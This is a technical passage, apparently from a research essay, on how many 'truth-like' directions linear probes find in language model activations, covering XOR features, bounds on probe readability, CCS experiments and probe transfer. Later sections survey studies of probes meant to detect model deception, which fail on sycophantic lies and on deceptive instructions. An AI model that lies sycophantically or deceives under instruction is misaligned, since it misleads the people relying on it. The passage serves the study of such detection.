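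Other attempts had mixed results. One researcher tested an unnamed internal model on 100,000 Amazon reviews, again with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes identified the name and the review's sentiment with over 90 percent accuracy each, but their XOR with at most 75 percent. Another group found that XOR probes on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, exceeded 75 percent only at the last layer and at one point in training. The Amazon result was preliminary, but it shows that a model can represent two features clearly without their XOR being clearly readable.

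### XOR as a by-product

A model does not have to compute XOR deliberately for a probe to read it. For features with values of 0 and 1,

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab.

The product ab is 1 only when features a and b are both true, so it is their AND. If the network stores ab along its own direction, a probe can compute the XOR of a and b as a + b − 2ab. Marks gave the example of a model that represents "first name is Michael" and "last name is Jordan". It would be useful for the model to represent "is Michael Jordan" as well, and a probe could then read the XOR of the first two features.

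The separate direction is essential. A probe can compute a AND b by setting a threshold on their sum, but it has only one threshold, which it applies last, so it cannot subtract the result from anything. The network has to apply a non-linear function such as ReLU before the probe reads its activations.

Exact ANDs are not necessary. Another researcher suggested that a network might write feature a along a slightly different direction when b is present, because the two features compete for the same neurons or attention heads. This difference appears only when both are present, so it carries the same information as ab. Marks favoured a similar explanation, in which a probe adds up weak signals from many features that are each slightly correlated with ab. He found it a little surprising that such signals would be accurate enough to explain how well his probes did.

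The random layers of Hänni and colleagues make the ANDs of all pairs of sparse features readable, so by the formula above they should make the XORs readable too. This seems to conflict with Marks's shuffled model. Fabien Roger tested a simpler case by passing vectors of +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialised layers. Probes could read the XORs when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when each coordinate was a separate feature.

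One likely reason is that redundant features leave a layer more room to represent their XORs. If 100 features are independent, they have 4,950 pairwise XORs, all uncorrelated with one another. In a layer with 100 coordinates, the bound from Shi and colleagues implies that linear probes can explain at most about 2 percent of an XOR's variance on average. If the 100 coordinates instead hold ten copies of each of 10 features, there are only 45 XORs, and the layer has room for all of them. Roger thought transformers are often highly redundant, but perhaps not redundant enough for this to explain the XORs.

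In a later toy model, useful computation produced XORs as a by-product. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 neurons on the ANDs of all pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. In the solution it learned, each neuron gave every input one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, with no visible pattern. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. With a constant of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, the neurons in each class have these outputs:

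| a | b | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 for a, −0.25 for b | −0.25 for a, 0.1 for b | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives AND. Adding the two inner columns, subtracting twice the last one and multiplying by 20/3 gives XOR. The four columns are linearly independent, so training on AND alone also made every other function of a and b readable as a weighted sum of them.

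Newgas offered this as an explanation of Marks's results. It also suggests why ordinary probes tend to find the original features. Standard training methods penalise large weights, and reading XOR takes weights about two and a half times as large as reading a does, based on the figures in the table and allowing for the number of neurons in each class. The explanation depends on sparse inputs. With ten or more of the 100 inputs active, training began to favour cruder solutions, such as outputting 0.4(a + b) for every pair, which gives no information about XOR beyond what a and b already provide.

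### XORs computed in case they are useful

The other explanation is that the model computes XORs because they sometimes help. Shah pointed out that a model needs XOR with "not" to work out the effect of a negation. Another commenter suggested that the early layers compute many combinations before the model has enough information to determine which will be useful, and later layers use the ones that are.

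Training can produce features that do not help to predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identified two ways this happens. A feature may help to predict tokens further ahead, because attention makes it available at later positions. It may also be useful at other positions in the text, and appear everywhere because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

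They tested this on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that did not affect the next legal move, they could not distinguish the influence of next-move prediction from zero, but the other two influences were positive. This makes it plausible that a model would compute the XOR of "not" with other features even where it doesn't help. It is harder to see how the finding would explain the XOR of "true" with "banana", which is presumably not useful anywhere.

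When a task does require XOR, a network can learn to compute it in a specific layer. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), small transformers learned a rule that determines each cell in a row from the XOR of three cells in the row before. After the first layer, linear probes could partly read the neighbouring cells, but they could read the XOR no better than chance. After the second layer, the probes read the XOR with 98.4 percent accuracy.

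A successful probe does not show that a model computed what the probe finds for a purpose. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examined a transformer whose task has a known formula. Linear probes could read the formula's intermediate results from the trained network, in some cases explaining 96 percent of the variance. They could also read these results to a substantial extent before the network was trained. Marks's shuffled model was therefore an important control, but it rules out only XORs that arise without training, not those that are by-products of useful computation.

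### From pairs to exponentially many

Marks worried that if a model represented the XOR of any two features it represents, it would have exponentially many features. Given a, b and c, it would represent a XOR b and therefore also (a XOR b) XOR c. Continuing in this way gives one XOR for every non-empty subset of the features. N features have 2^N − 1 such subsets, so a model thought to have 50 features would have about 10^15.

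He also pointed out that linear probes should then generalise very badly. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth only on statements about geography, and the model also represents the XOR of truth with "about geography". On the training data, this XOR is always the reverse of truth, so it predicts truth just as well. If the model represents both equally strongly, the probe gives them weights of equal size and opposite sign. On statements about other subjects, the XOR matches truth, so the two contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. But probes often generalise fairly well in practice, and Marks's own truth probe worked on "Bob" statements after training only on "Alice" ones.

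Shah replied that the original features are probably stronger. If activations vary twice as much along the truth direction as along the XOR direction, a probe that separates the training data as widely as possible also gives truth twice the weight, so truth contributes four times as much to the score as the XOR does. On new subjects the XOR's contribution reverses, and the score falls from 4 + 1 = 5 to 4 − 1 = 3, which is closer to zero but has the same sign. Marks's data fit this. "Not" appeared along the direction in which the activations varied most and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

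Shah expected XORs of three or more features to be even weaker than XORs of two, or absent. If XORs are accidental by-products, each added feature requires another accident. If models compute XORs because they are useful, combinations of many features should rarely be useful enough to compute. Either way, N features would give about N²/2 XORs instead of 2^N.

Marks was not fully convinced by the argument from usefulness, because the XORs of two features in his experiments already seemed useless. If the model computes XORs indiscriminately, something must stop it from combining the XORs with one another. But a model might, for example, combine "not" with every other feature and stop there, which would produce no XORs of three features. Another commenter predicted that a model would combine only its most prominent features. Neither Marks's experiments nor the replications measured how quickly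 XORs weaken as they combine more features.

### How many XORs a layer can hold

The width of the layer limits how many of these combined features linear probes can read, whatever the network computes. Someone in the discussion asked whether any function could map n yes-no features to activations so that linear probes could read the XOR of every subset. Another participant used a theorem by Jürgen Forster to show that such a function needs at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions.

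To see why, write a table with one row for each of the N = 2^n possible inputs and one column for each subset of the features. The entry is +1 if an even number of features in the subset are true and −1 if an odd number are. For two features, the table is:

| Input (a, b) | Empty subset | a | b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
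| (1, 1) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If probes can read every XOR, each row i of the table has a vector x_i (the activation with a 1 appended) and each column j has a vector y_j (the probe's weights and constant), and the sign of their inner product matches the entry in row i and column j. These vectors have D entries, where D is one more than the width of the layer. We need to show that D cannot be small.

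Forster proved that we can transform the vectors so that they all have length 1 and the x_i are spread evenly in every direction, without changing the sign of any inner product between an x_i and a y_j. (We may first have to move some of the x_i very slightly.) Spread evenly means that for any y_j, the squares of its inner products with all N of the x_i add up to exactly N/D. Each inner product has an absolute value of at most 1, so its absolute value is at least as large as its square. The absolute values therefore add up to at least N/D for each y_j, and to at least N²/D over all N of the y_j.

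Now multiply each inner product by the corresponding entry in the table. The signs match, so every result is positive and the total is the same. But the total can be at most N times the spectral norm of the table, which is the largest factor by which the table, as a matrix, can stretch a vector. Therefore N²/D is at most N times the spectral norm, or

D ≥ N / (spectral norm).

Any two columns of the table agree on exactly half the inputs, so they are at right angles. Each column also has length √N, so the table, as a matrix, multiplies every vector's length by exactly √N. D is therefore at least N/√N = √N = 2^(n/2).

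At a width of 4,096, D is 4,097. The bound is 2^12 = 4,096 for 24 features, just below D, but about 5,793 for 25. So no network of this width can make every XOR of 25 features linearly readable on all inputs, however many parameters it has. LLaMA-2-13B, with a width of 5,120, has the same limit of 24 features.

This does not show that 24 is achievable. A simple design reaches 12 by giving each of the 2^12 − 1 = 4,095 non-empty subsets its own coordinate. If the probes have to return the exact value of each XOR and not just its sign, 12 is the most possible, because the columns are linearly independent. The same reasoning gives the limits for XORs of only a few features:

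| What probes must read exactly, on all inputs | Most features at a width of 4,096 |
|---|---|
| The features and all XORs of two | 90 |
| The features and all XORs of two or three | 29 |
| All XORs | 12 |

A real network can exceed these limits if some combinations of features never occur, or if few features are active at once. Even so, the limits are a reason to expect XORs to get weaker as they involve more features.

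Forster's bound also limits how many rivals to truth can arise from combining features with XOR. Suppose that for the XOR of any subset of m question features, a probe can read that XOR combined with the answer word. Among statements ending in "Yes", the answer word is constant, so the same probes read the XORs themselves. By the bound, m is then at most 24 in a network of width 4,096. That allows at most about 17 million (2^24) rivals, and choosing among that many takes 24 bits.

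### Many labellings of few points

The limit of 24 features and 2^24 XORs is consistent with the sign-pattern construction, which had 2^4,096 truth-like directions at the same width. The sign patterns label only 4,096 facts, and each fact has its own coordinate, so each can be labelled independently of the others.

The XORs of 25 features are labellings of 2^25 inputs, or about 34 million, and there are 2^25 such XORs. Forster's theorem shows that no arrangement of the inputs as points at this width makes all the XORs linear at once, because any two of them disagree on exactly half the inputs and each has to be right on every input. This limit is not due to a shortage of linear labellings, since Cover's theorem gives more than 2^53,000 of them for that many points in general position at the same width.

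The groups-of-facts argument is like the sign patterns in this respect. Each of its 2^300 combinations assigns signs to 300 groups, and every question in a group lies along the same direction, so there are only 300 independent choices for a probe. Forster's theorem doesn't change that count. The count would change if questions belonged to several groups and the right answer depended on the XOR of their sides, because the probe would then need a separate direction for the XOR.

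## When two truth-like directions count as different, and what experiments found

Most experiments on truth probes have measured directions, but two different directions can give the same labelling. To interpret these experiments, we need to know when a new direction is also a new candidate for truth.

### Two toy datasets

Suppose that every true statement has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). A probe along any coordinate axis, such as (1, 0, …, 0), then gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1. The d axes are orthogonal, yet they all give the same labelling. At a width of 4,096, counting orthogonal truth-like directions in this cluster dataset gives 4,096, while counting labellings gives only two, the truth and its reverse.

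The sign-pattern construction gives each fact its own direction, with the true statement of fact i at e_i and the false one at −e_i. Two orthogonal sign patterns then always label half the facts oppositely. With four facts, for example, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) label the first and last facts the same way and the other two oppositely.

A small angle between two probes also doesn't show that they give the same answers. For example, we can add a third coordinate that is zero for every statement, and put two facts at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Probes along (1, 1, 10) and (1, −1, 10) have a cosine of 0.98 but give opposite answers on the second fact. Their large third entries make them nearly parallel without affecting any answer. We can therefore learn little from the angle between two probes until we know how the activations vary.

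### Twenty orthogonal probes

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. The experiments used GPT-J and UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters and a width of 1,024. Roger kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90 percent accuracy, and ran everything with 10 random seeds.

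Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75 percent accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Part of this comes from the scoring rule, which keeps the better of a probe's two readings. But in the separate-facts dataset at UnifiedQA's width, the same rule would give a random probe only about 51 percent. Burns doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. He also pointed out that going from 75 to 95 percent still removes four fifths of the errors.

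Roger then trained a single CCS probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well as a separate probe for each. Using an idea from Nora Belrose, Roger trained a second probe whose direction had to be orthogonal to the first, a third orthogonal to both, and so on up to 20 probes. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92 percent accurate and the second was 91 percent accurate, and accuracy fell only slightly over all 20.

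More recent models give similar results. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for right and wrong answers. They then used labels to train probes to detect the deceptive arguments, removing each probe's direction before training the next. They found about 20 useful directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion.

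The directions CCS finds are not selected at random from these. When Roger ran ordinary CCS with different seeds, it found fairly similar directions, at least on datasets where CCS was accurate. Roger considered a cosine similarity of 0.4 high, and for two random directions in 1,024 dimensions, that value would be almost 13 standard deviations from zero.

The probes were accurate, but on questions outside the training set their loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than the best constant guess. They often classified both answers to a question as true, or both as false, but were still accurate because they usually gave the right answer a higher probability of being true. Roger concluded that the probes had badly overfitted and recommended more data or stronger regularisation. Burns thought that accuracy mattered much more than loss, and that an unsupervised method can always include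 the new questions in its training data.

### One feature or twenty

Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that choosing the right one would take more than the few bits Burns expected to remain. Sums of the orthogonal probes also tended to have low loss and high accuracy, once their scale and constant were adjusted. Including or leaving out each of 20 probes gives 2^20 combinations, so Roger estimated that choosing the right one would take at least 20 bits.

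Burns agreed that CCS does not find a unique direction, but did not think the 20 probes were 20 different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many planes fit between them, and each plane has its own direction. He was interested in how many of the directions were functionally different, and would count them as equivalent if they all sorted statements into roughly the same two groups.

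Burns would be right about the cluster dataset. Twenty of its axes can be combined into over a million different sums, but these all give the same labelling, so choosing among them takes no bits.

For UnifiedQA, the accuracies limit how different the probes can be. On a yes-no question, two probes disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong, so a probe with 92 percent accuracy and another with 91 percent disagree on at least 1 percent of questions and at most 17 percent. Even the maximum is far below the 50 percent for orthogonal sign patterns. But a small disagreement could still matter, because the answer most people would give may match the truth on nine ordinary questions out of ten, so one of the 20 probes could be detecting popular opinion rather than truth.

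One commenter wondered whether combining the 20 probes would work better than using the best one alone. If each probe were right 91 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would almost never be wrong. So if the vote did no better than the individual probes, that would show that they make the same mistakes. Roger did not expect much improvement, because a weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe that training could have found. Another participant thought that averaging would often help on new questions.

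### Why removing one direction can be enough

The other main result seems to contradict the existence of 20 good probes. Roger subtracted the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones, and removed the resulting direction from every activation. The accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression fell to about 50 percent. Removing the direction that CCS had found lowered accuracy by only one point.

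The commenter Alex Mennen gave a short proof that one removal can erase a linear feature however many probes find it. Suppose that some probe recovers the feature f exactly, so f(x) = v·x + c for every activation x. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The direction to remove is Σv. Any probe trained afterwards can use only a direction w at right angles to Σv, and the covariance between its score and the feature is

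Cov(w·x, v·x) = wᵀΣv = 0.

No remaining linear score is correlated with the feature. If the activations are normally distributed, uncorrelated scores are also independent, so the remaining scores contain no information about f.

For a yes-no feature, Σv points along the difference between the two class averages, which is the direction Roger removed. In the cluster dataset, that direction is (1, 1, …, 1), and removing it moves every activation to zero. Removing the first axis instead leaves d − 1 other axes that work just as well. The CCS objective doesn't favor (1, 1, …, 1) over a single axis, because either one separates the classes perfectly.

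Much of Roger's result follows from linear algebra, as another commenter suspected. When the true and false statements have the same average and are equal in number, logistic regression fits those data best with all its weights at zero.

However, a classifier can be accurate even when the averages are equal. Suppose that 90 percent of true statements score 1 and the rest score −9, while 90 percent of false statements score −1 and the rest score 9. Both averages are zero, but a probe that classifies statements by the sign of their score is right 90 percent of the time. Roger mentioned that such counterexamples exist. They are possible because a few extreme points can shift an average without much effect on accuracy.

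Burns took the result as a sign that there is functionally only one truth-like feature, but the separate-facts dataset would give the same result. The direction to remove is also (1, 1, …, 1) there, and removing it does not change the score of any sign pattern with equally many +1 and −1 entries. An enormous number of labellings therefore keep their low loss, and CCS would return one of them, with an accuracy of about 50 percent. In the cluster dataset, no probe could have a loss below 0.2 after the removal, so the loss would distinguish the two cases even though the accuracy does not.

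The table compares the two toy datasets, at a width of 1,024, with Roger's results.

| Measurement | Cluster dataset | Separate-facts dataset | Roger's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a random probe | 100% | about 51% | about 75% on easy datasets |
| Accuracy of a second, orthogonal CCS probe | 100% | about 51% | 91% on UnifiedQA |
| Accuracy after removing the difference of averages | 50% | about 51% | about 50% |
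| Labellings with low loss | 2 | 2^1,024 − 2 | unknown |

A second, orthogonal probe is nearly as accurate on UnifiedQA as on the cluster dataset, while random probes score about halfway between their results on the two toy datasets. The second probe's result supports Burns's interpretation for ordinary questions, but it is weak evidence about rivals to truth, such as popular opinion, because they mostly match the truth on those questions.

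### When the probe finds something else

To find out whether a layer has functionally different candidates, researchers need questions on which the candidates disagree. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* reports several experiments with such questions on three models, the largest of which was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes in each setting, differing only in their random starting weights. They also tried two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means, which divides data into clusters. Neither method takes into account whether the two probabilities are consistent.

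In one experiment, the model had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the researchers ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. On Chinchilla, PCA, k-means and CCS all identified the sentiment well without the extra word, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent with it. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the extra word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100 percent accuracy. The sentiment was still visible in the activations, but less prominent. As Shah suggested, the probes had probably found an XOR of the extra word with the answer.

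A more realistic version of the experiment inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it's positive", again at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not represent an opinion, since checking whether Alice's word matches the proposed answer would give the same result. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, it took several repetitions of Alice's view to produce a similar effect.

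The most informative experiment for counting truth-like directions used a prompt that showed Alice classifying texts by topic and explained that she refused to answer "company" because she was an anti-capitalist. The prompt never stated her opinion on the question being asked. Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer and most of the others gave the correct one, while on other topics the probes generally did well. CCS could therefore reach at least two labellings from the same activations, depending only on the starting weights. The two labellings agree on most other topics but disagree about companies, so they differ on roughly half the questions.

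These experiments show that CCS can return a rival that researchers have planted, but they do not measure how many rivals an ordinary dataset contains. Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts that someone might plausibly use in practice. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally. CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that the CCS loss matters less than which contrast is most prominent in the activations.

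Canavan and colleagues later repeated the planted-opinion test with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta. On school mathematics problems, a character's approval of a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

They also found a rival that nobody had planted: political leaning. Nearly all the methods sorted a collection of political statements by leaning, even with a prompt about whether each statement was factually correct. The exception was a vote among many principal components, which followed factual correctness more closely. In general, voting among 128 or 256 unsupervised probes gave only partial protection, as expected if many of the probes made the same mistakes.

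A truth-like direction may also track the answer the model is about to give instead of truth. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that linear probes could predict a model's "True" or "False" output from its activations whether its instructions were truthful, neutral or deceptive. This output usually matches how the model would otherwise label the statement when the instructions are truthful, but the two should differ when the instructions are deceptive.

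### Probes that agree in training and disagree later

Work on the geometry of truth mostly uses probes trained with labels, which makes it easier to see what transfers. The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

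Truth-like directions have differed most clearly on negated statements. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a direction in a model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements, such as "The Sun is a star", but 0.079 on negated ones. For affirmative statements, "true" gives the same labels as "true if affirmative, false if negated", so a probe trained only on affirmative statements could learn either one, no matter how many statements are used. A direction fitted to both kinds of statement scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

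This problem is more serious in some layers than in others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using statements about which country a city is in. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. They scored about 0 on negated versions in layers 4 to 10, but handled both kinds by the middle layers. Earlier work had studied layer 12 and proposed that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which reverses with negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the two directions explained about equal shares of the truth-related variation at that layer. The reversing direction dominated in earlier layers and faded in later ones, so the two-dimensional structure seems to be a stage in the model's processing.

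Probes also fail to transfer to harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present along another direction. The direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, made the probes for simple facts nearly orthogonal to the original ones. Roger had seen a related effect in GPT-J, where adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse at the last layer but less so eight layers earlier.

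Some researchers have concluded that models have a separate truth direction for each task. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets, from trivia to mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. Probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions, but rarely between dissimilar ones. When the researchers forced each probe to use few coordinates, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different coordinates. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions from science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions in five models, and found no cosine above 0.31.

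The toy datasets show why low cosines alone do not establish this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probe transfer directly in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes generalised well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to match a user's stated belief, and on prompts that asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

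| Training data | New data | AUROC on training type | AUROC on new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative facts (Vicidomini) | Negated facts | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Counts over two cities (Poulis and colleagues) | Counts over five cities | nearly 1 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary truths (Ying and colleagues) | Sycophantic lies | above 0.95 | about 0.55 |
| Dishonest role-play (Ying and colleagues) | Ordinary truths | above 0.95 | about 0.28 |

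The last result is less surprising than it looks, because the role-play reverses which statements count as honest.

A single probe trained on all these types did well on each. Ying and colleagues also extracted five mutually orthogonal directions that were accurate across all types. After removing general directions like these, they still found others that worked for one type but did hardly better than chance on the rest. They concluded that general and type-specific truth directions coexist.

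Azizian and colleagues found that training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem, but their main test was on a task missing from the mixture, while Ying and colleagues included every type in training. Both results can be true, because a direction that works for all known tasks can exist even if training on only some of them is not enough to identify it.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found the same thing for deception. Probes trained on role-played deception scored between 0.61 and 0.87 on three new kinds of deceptive behaviour. When they restricted the probes to between 8 and 15 well-chosen principal components, the scores came close to those of probes trained on the new data, but they had used labelled examples of the new behaviour to choose the components. On the harder cases, the probes did worse when restricted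 instead to the components with the most variance or to those the original probe relied on most.

The number of directions needed to represent truth therefore depends on the material. On facts that the model had learned well, Vicidomini found that a single direction scored 0.938, close to the 0.989 of a full linear probe. On a mixture of obscure facts and common misconceptions, the single direction scored 0.638 and the full probe 0.841. Truth and falsehood also may not be opposite ends of one direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models and found that they were not exact opposites.

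It is also unclear which of these directions the models use. Ying and colleagues found that changing a smaller Llama model's activations along the specific directions usually made it slightly better at preferring correct answers to incorrect ones, while changing them along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction may be only a combination that a probe can read, like the combinations of groups in the previous section. However, the effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions.

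### Counting by disagreement

Counting functionally distinct features would require measuring how often probes disagree on new questions. Accuracy is not enough, because two probes that are each right 91 percent of the time may make the same mistakes or different ones. Orthogonality is not enough either, because orthogonal probes agree on everything in the cluster dataset but on only half the facts in the separate-facts dataset.

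The researcher could train many CCS probes, using different starting weights and Roger's orthogonality constraint, and keep those whose loss stays low on new pairs. They would then run the remaining probes on the same new questions, flip the answers of any probe that disagrees with a chosen reference probe more than half the time, and group probes that disagree on only a few questions, for example fewer than 5 percent. The number of groups is the number of functionally distinct candidates at that tolerance. Roger's 20 probes might form one group or several, and so might the nearly 100 directions Boxo and colleagues found.

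A corrected version of the cosine can estimate disagreement from the probes' weights. For two probe directions u and v, the Mahalanobis cosine is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores. Any two axes in the cluster dataset have an ordinary cosine of 0 and a Mahalanobis cosine of 1. Orthogonal sign patterns in the separate-facts dataset have a value of 0 on both measures. For the directions (1, 1, 10) and (1, −1, 10), the ordinary cosine is 0.98 and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0, because the third coordinate never varies.

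If the scores are normally distributed around the probes' thresholds, two probes with correlation r disagree on a fraction arccos(r)/π of questions. They disagree on 4.5 percent of questions when the correlation is 0.99, and on 14 percent when it is 0.9. Highly correlated probes can therefore give different answers to many questions.

The correction makes a large difference in real models. Ying and colleagues estimated that the activations they studied varied mainly within fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so an ordinary cosine mostly compares weights that have little effect on the scores. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent. The fit is probably this close partly because each dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, so agreeing with that probe is almost the same as classifying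 correctly.

Any such count depends on which questions are used. A dataset of only affirmative statements would not distinguish truth from the feature that reverses under negation, and one without companies would not show Alice's opinion as a separate feature. The sample also has to be large enough, because two probes that disagree on 1 percent of questions have about a 5 percent chance of agreeing on all of 300 randomly chosen ones.

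Unlike accuracy, disagreement can be measured without labels, so researchers could look for it on questions that no human can answer. Burns expected a model's own view to differ from what a human would say on those questions.

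## Effective dimension and the information needed to single out the truth

We can count candidates for truth by grouping probes by how often they disagree. Another way follows from the second commenter's proposal that "feature" should mean something like effective dimension, which grows as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. The commenter saw little use in counting the states themselves, partly because the number depends on how finely we distinguish them, and partly because we can understand a network without listing every state. We only need to find the right basis, a small set of directions from which we can work out the rest.

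The sign-pattern construction shows why this is appealing. It has 2^d patterns, too many to list, but each pattern's score is the sum of an activation's d coordinates, each multiplied by plus or minus one according to the pattern. The d coordinates are therefore enough to work out how every pattern will classify the activation.

### Four ways to measure effective dimension

The commenter gave no formula, but several standard ones fit the description. The simplest is rank, the number of linearly independent directions in which the activations vary. The construction stores each of its d facts on a separate coordinate, so its rank is d.

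Rank counts a direction in full even if the activations barely vary along it. The participation ratio gives such directions less weight. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the principal components, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²).

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that the participation ratio equals n when n of the variances are equal and the rest are zero. If one of the n is smaller than the others, the ratio falls between n − 1 and n, which makes it a "softer" version of rank. In the construction, each coordinate is +1 or −1 for one in every d facts and zero for the rest, so its variance is 1/d. The d variances sum to 1 and their squares sum to 1/d, so the participation ratio is d.

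We can also take the logarithm of the number of labellings directly. The 2^d sign patterns give log₂(2^d) = d.

The last measure, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, comes from learning theory. It is the largest number of questions that the probes can label in every possible way. The probes in the construction can label all d facts in every way, so their VC dimension is d. It cannot be higher for CCS probes at any layer of width d because, by Cover's formula, they can label d + 1 questions in at most 2^(d+1) − 2 ways, two fewer than the total possible.

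(Normalisation removes one dimension and two labellings. Three of the measures then give d − 1, and the logarithm is very slightly less than d.)

All four measures also give 1 for the cluster dataset, where counting orthogonal truth-like directions gave d. Effective dimension therefore matches Burns's view that such directions amount to one feature.

The measures can differ widely when some directions are much stronger than others. In the earlier example of 400 groups of facts with a common truth direction, every statement has a component of 1 or −1 along the common direction and another along its own group's direction. The variance is 1 along the common direction but only 1/400 along each group's direction.

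| Measure | Cluster dataset | Sign-pattern construction | 400 groups with a common truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | d | 400 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | d | about 4 |
| Log₂ of the number of labellings | 1 | d | 400 |
| VC dimension | 1 | d | 400 |

In the last column, the participation ratio is 4 but there are 2^400 labellings. So a low participation ratio shows that a few directions stand out, but it is poor evidence that a layer has few truth-like labellings.

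The logarithm also differs from the other measures when there are many more questions than coordinates. At a width of 4,096, a million questions have up to about 2^38,400 linear labellings, so the logarithm can reach about 9.4 times the width, while the other three measures cannot exceed 4,096.

### Measurements in language models

Language models have low participation ratios. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained networks with 12 layers and a width of 768, and found about 25 effective dimensions in the layers that process the input before the network produces its prediction. Changing the training so that every layer pointed towards the output reduced this to 14, while a variant with a fixed rotation between two layers had about twice the usual number. Both did about as well as the ordinary networks on Oskin's benchmarks, so the participation ratio can vary more than threefold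 without much effect on measured ability.

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts with one-word answers, the region most closely tied to the next token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, and this number did not grow with the model's width. Part of this stability may come from the method, which limits the main part of the region to between 2 and 12 directions. More varied prompts gave higher numbers. The models' output got worse when Guda disturbed the remaining directions, along which activations vary much less, so a direction can affect a model's output while adding almost nothing to the participation ratio.

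We also cannot identify the right basis from the number of dimensions alone. Oskin found that two networks trained from different random starting points represented their concepts in nearly orthogonal sets of directions, although they performed equally well.

### Superposition and the d² log d limit

A more basic problem is that defining features by effective dimension rules out superposition. At a single layer, neither the rank nor the participation ratio can exceed d, so no layer could have more features than coordinates. In the pentagon example, two coordinates store five features. If one feature is active at a time and all five are equally common, both the rank and the participation ratio are 2, even though a probe can identify the active feature every time.

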